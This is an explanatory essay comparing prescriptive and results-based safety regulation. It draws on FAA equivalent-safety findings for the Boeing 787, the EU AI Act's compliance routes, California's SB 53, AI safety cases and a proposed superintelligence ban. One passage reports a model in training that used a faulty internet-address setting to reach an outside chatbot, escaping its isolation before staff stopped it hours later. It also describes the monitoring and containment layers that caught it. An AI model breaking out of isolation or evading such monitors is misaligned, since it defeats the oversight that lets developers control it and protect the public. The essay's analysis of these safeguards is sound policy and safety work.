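A *prescriptive rule* tells builders what to build. A *results-based rule*, which engineers also call goal-setting, tells them what the product must achieve and lets them choose the method. For example, a legislature worried about AI agents deleting users' files could require every agent to get a second AI's approval before deleting anything. It could instead require that agents delete files without permission in fewer than one task in a million. Under the results-based rule, a developer could use a second AI, restrict the agent's access to files, or train the agent differently.

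Legislators may prescribe a design because it is good enough and easy to check, even if they don't believe it is the only safe one. An inspector can see at once whether an agent has a second AI attached, but would have to watch about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. But once the rule is in force, every other design is illegal, whatever the legislators' reason for choosing this one.

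A results-based rule can work even if only one design is safe, because perfect tests would pass only that one. But tests make mistakes. Suppose there are ten designs, and a test passes every safe one but also passes 10% of the unsafe ones. If five designs are safe, those five will pass along with 0.5 unsafe ones on average, so a design that passes has about a 91% chance of being safe. If only one design is safe, it will pass along with 0.9 unsafe ones on average, and the chance falls to about 53%. In that case, legislators who were more than 53% sure which design was safe would do better to prescribe it.

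| | If only one design is safe | If several are safe |
|---|---|---|
| The rule prescribes a design | It works if legislators chose the right one. Otherwise every legal system is dangerous. | It excludes the others, perhaps including the best, and gives every system the same weaknesses. |
| The rule sets a result | It works if the tests are very good. Otherwise dangerous systems pass too. | Developers can use any of them, but checking costs more. |

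Many safety laws combine the two kinds of rule. They prescribe a design but let builders use a different one if they prove it is as safe. Aviation rules have worked this way for decades.

### A flap lever in the wrong place

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, requires the wing flap lever to be on top of the pedestal between the pilots, behind the throttles, and at least ten inches behind the landing gear control. Boeing designed the 787 with the lever to the right of the throttles, so the aircraft broke the rule.

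The FAA can still certify such an aircraft if other features compensate and provide an *equivalent level of safety*. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) sets out the current steps:

1. The manufacturer asks for the exception and supplies the data.
2. The FAA office in charge of the project writes a paper that states the manufacturer's position and the FAA's own.
3. A separate FAA directorate reviews the paper, partly by comparing it with similar cases, and must approve the exception before the agency certifies the design.
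4. The FAA publishes a memo that identifies the rule, the features that depart from it and the features that compensate, and explains why the result is as safe.

The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006), the memo for Boeing's lever, is older than this version of the procedure but follows the same pattern. The FAA had no written guidance on why the lever had to be behind the throttles, so its staff had to work out the rule's purpose before they could judge whether the two positions were equally safe. They concluded that the rule was meant to keep pilots from moving the wrong control by mistake.

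The case for the new position rested on four points:

- Seven earlier Boeing models had the levers in the same or similar relative positions. They had flown more than 480 million hours, and nobody had reported a problem with the arrangement.
- The lever was further to the side of the throttles than the rule required, which made up for its not being behind them.
- A pilot has to lift the flap lever out of a notch before turning it, whereas the throttles only turn.
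- The airspeed displays also show markings that move with the flaps, which gives pilots another chance to notice a mistake.

The manager of the directorate signed the finding on 14 September 2006. Boeing did not have to show that the prescribed position was dangerous or that no third position would work.

The flying record was the strongest evidence. If pilots had reported every mix-up, 480 million hours without a report would make a rate above one mix-up per 160 million hours very unlikely. Pilots don't report every mix-up, but they would surely have reported a common problem. No developer has a comparable record for a highly capable AI, and companies replace their models within months. Developers would have to rely more on evidence like the notch, which explains why a particular failure is unlikely.

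### When the prescribed design is worse, or the new one is riskier

A prescriptive rule can reject a design that works better than one it allows. FAA rules gave some aircraft exits ten seconds for the door to open and then six for the escape slide to inflate. Boeing wanted to use slides on the 787 that might take longer than six seconds. The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005) allowed this, provided that tests showed the door and slide together were ready within ten seconds. An exit that takes two seconds for the door and eight for the slide breaks the original rule, even though it is ready six seconds sooner than a compliant exit that takes ten and six. Similarly, a law that specifies how well one AI safeguard must perform could exclude a system that is safer as a whole.

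A new design can also have dangers that the rules don't cover, but regulators can allow it without lowering the safety standard by adding requirements. The 787's fuselage was made largely of plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, and the existing rules did not adequately cover how it would behave in a crash. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) therefore added requirements so that the new material would protect passengers as well as the existing rules were meant to.

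Regulators can also rule out alternatives to some requirements. For commercial space launches, the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020) lets an applicant use an alternative approach only if the applicant "clearly and convincingly" demonstrates that it is as safe as the required one. It allows no alternative to certain requirements, including the basic limits on risk to the public. An applicant can propose a different way to stay within those limits, but not a higher limit.

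A rule that doesn't allow alternatives can create extra work for the regulator too. The FAA's rule on evaluating fuel tank safety originally didn't allow them, so the agency had to amend it before manufacturers could use equivalent measures. It did so in *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002).

European regulators also invite outsiders to look for mistakes. *Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.675*, from the EU's aviation agency, EASA, concerns a small flap on the 787 that lacks the mechanical stops the rules require. The agency noted that the same drive moves larger surfaces that do have stops, and that a monitor shuts down the drive if those surfaces travel too far. Its procedure calls for a panel of experts and at least three weeks of public consultation on important exceptions like this one. Neither step guarantees the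 right decision, but critics can challenge the evidence before the agency decides.

### The EU's three routes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives AI companies a similar choice. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". These providers have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't prescribe an architecture or a training method.

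Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If they follow a harmonised standard, the law presumes that they comply, but only with the duties it covers. Providers who do neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* notes that a similar duty in Article 53 covers general-purpose models more widely.

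The provider therefore carries the burden of proof on every route, but following the code or the standards makes it lighter. A company that wants to use an unusual method has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate, but doesn't have to show that the code's measures would fail. "Adequate" is a different test from the FAA's "equivalent", because the provider has to meet the duties in the Act, not necessarily match each of the code's measures. For high-risk systems, the 2024 Act comes closer to the FAA's test. Article 41 requires a provider that doesn't follow the Commission's common specifications, where they exist, to justify its solution as at least equivalent.

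CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission confirmed in August 2025 that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Companies don't have to sign it, but most will probably find it cheaper to follow the code than to argue for another approach, so their practices may become more alike even though the law permits variety. Many companies could then miss the same danger if the code omits it.

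In July 2026 the EU made its first substantial amendment to the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postpones the duties for many high-risk systems, adds prohibited uses, makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias, and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

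The delay illustrates a drawback of results-based law. According to a draft from the Council of the EU, it was caused by the late preparation of standards and by delays in setting up the bodies that enforce the Act and check compliance. The Act already stated what high-risk systems had to achieve, but companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to judge what was enough. A prescriptive law would have specified what to build, but it might have required a worse design.

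### California makes developers write down their own method

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, leaves even more to the developer. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the website TensorFeed, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

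The developer also has to follow its framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. So each company chooses its own safety method, and the law then holds the company to that choice. But no state agency has to approve the framework first, so a company could publish a weak one, follow it and comply with this part of the law. California has largely avoided the risk of prescribing the wrong design, but it relies on critics, customers and competitors to notice a poor one.

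OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* was written for both SB 53 and the EU's law, and it treats SB 53's catastrophic risks and the EU law's systemic risks as a single category. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI also backed a California bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Outside assessors could help judge whether a published method is any good, a question SB 53 leaves open.

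### How a safety case works

In many industries, a builder who may choose any method uses a *safety case* to explain why the chosen one is enough. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and their use later spread to other fields, including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using them to judge whether AI companies comply with future regulation.

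A safety case has three parts: a *claim* about what is safe and in what setting, *evidence* such as test results and design records, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim.

OpenAI's recent practice provides material for an example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company protects against its models during research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives many of the details. A simplified safety case for the research stage could look like this:

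- **Claim:** a model in training won't do serious harm through the internet.
- **Argument:** three layers of isolation keep the model offline. If it gets through them, monitors will notice and the company will stop it before it does much damage.
- **Evidence:** teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out and expose weaknesses. The company monitors all output from its most advanced models, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

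In September, a model in training used a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the job. A safety case that relied only on isolation would have failed. The case above partly holds because the monitoring worked, but its claim that the model could be stopped quickly would have been false at the time. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

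The same model needs a different safety case at each stage of development and deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at that stage. When employees start using the model, it has access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, which makes isolation much less useful. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and on monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious users. A safety case therefore supports a particular system in a particular setting and doesn't certify a type of design for every use.

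### How a safety case fails

Feakins and colleagues identify several ways safety cases go wrong, including leaving out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. They cite a published example that presents test results as evidence that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why those tests would have revealed the danger.

Another mistake is to start the safety case only when the product is finished. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on deployment and neglecting choices such as what to train a model on. A company that writes the safety case at the end also has a strong reason to defend a system it has already paid for.

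A safety case can also become *paper safety*, a document that exists only to approve what the company already wanted to do. Or people can file it away and never update it, though the system's users, surroundings and known faults keep changing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply answers the objection to bad safety cases, but a company under commercial pressure may still prefer evidence that supports its conclusion.

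OpenAI has moved some way towards starting earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

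The November document requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Unlike Boeing, which had to persuade a government agency, OpenAI's staff have to persuade other parts of their own organisation. Outsiders therefore have less reason to trust the review, though it may still be strict.

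### A ban until scientists agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further than any of these rules. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would cover every design, including those its signatories prefer.

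Such a rule would be stricter than a safety case because a developer with excellent evidence for its own system would still have to wait if scientists in general were not convinced. The statement doesn't say how broad the consensus must be or who would decide that it exists. Its supporters can argue that because one mistake with a superintelligence could harm everybody, the standard of proof should be very high and no single company or regulator should make the decision. Opponents can answer that scientists may keep disagreeing long after the evidence is good enough to act on.

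Even this ban doesn't assume that only one design can be safe. Scientists would have to agree that a particular design was safe, whether it was an AI that accepts correction, one with mathematically proven limits, or something nobody has thought of yet, but they wouldn't have to agree that every other design was dangerous.

Under the other rules, too, a design doesn't have to be the only safe one. Boeing had to defend one lever, a provider under Article 55 has to defend its own means of compliance, and a safety case is a defense of one system in one setting. SB 53 requires less, since a developer only has to publish its method and follow it. Someone who believes that only one design can be safe can still take part in any of these reviews, but they will have to show the regulator which part of the developer's evidence or argument fails, not just object that the design is the wrong kind.
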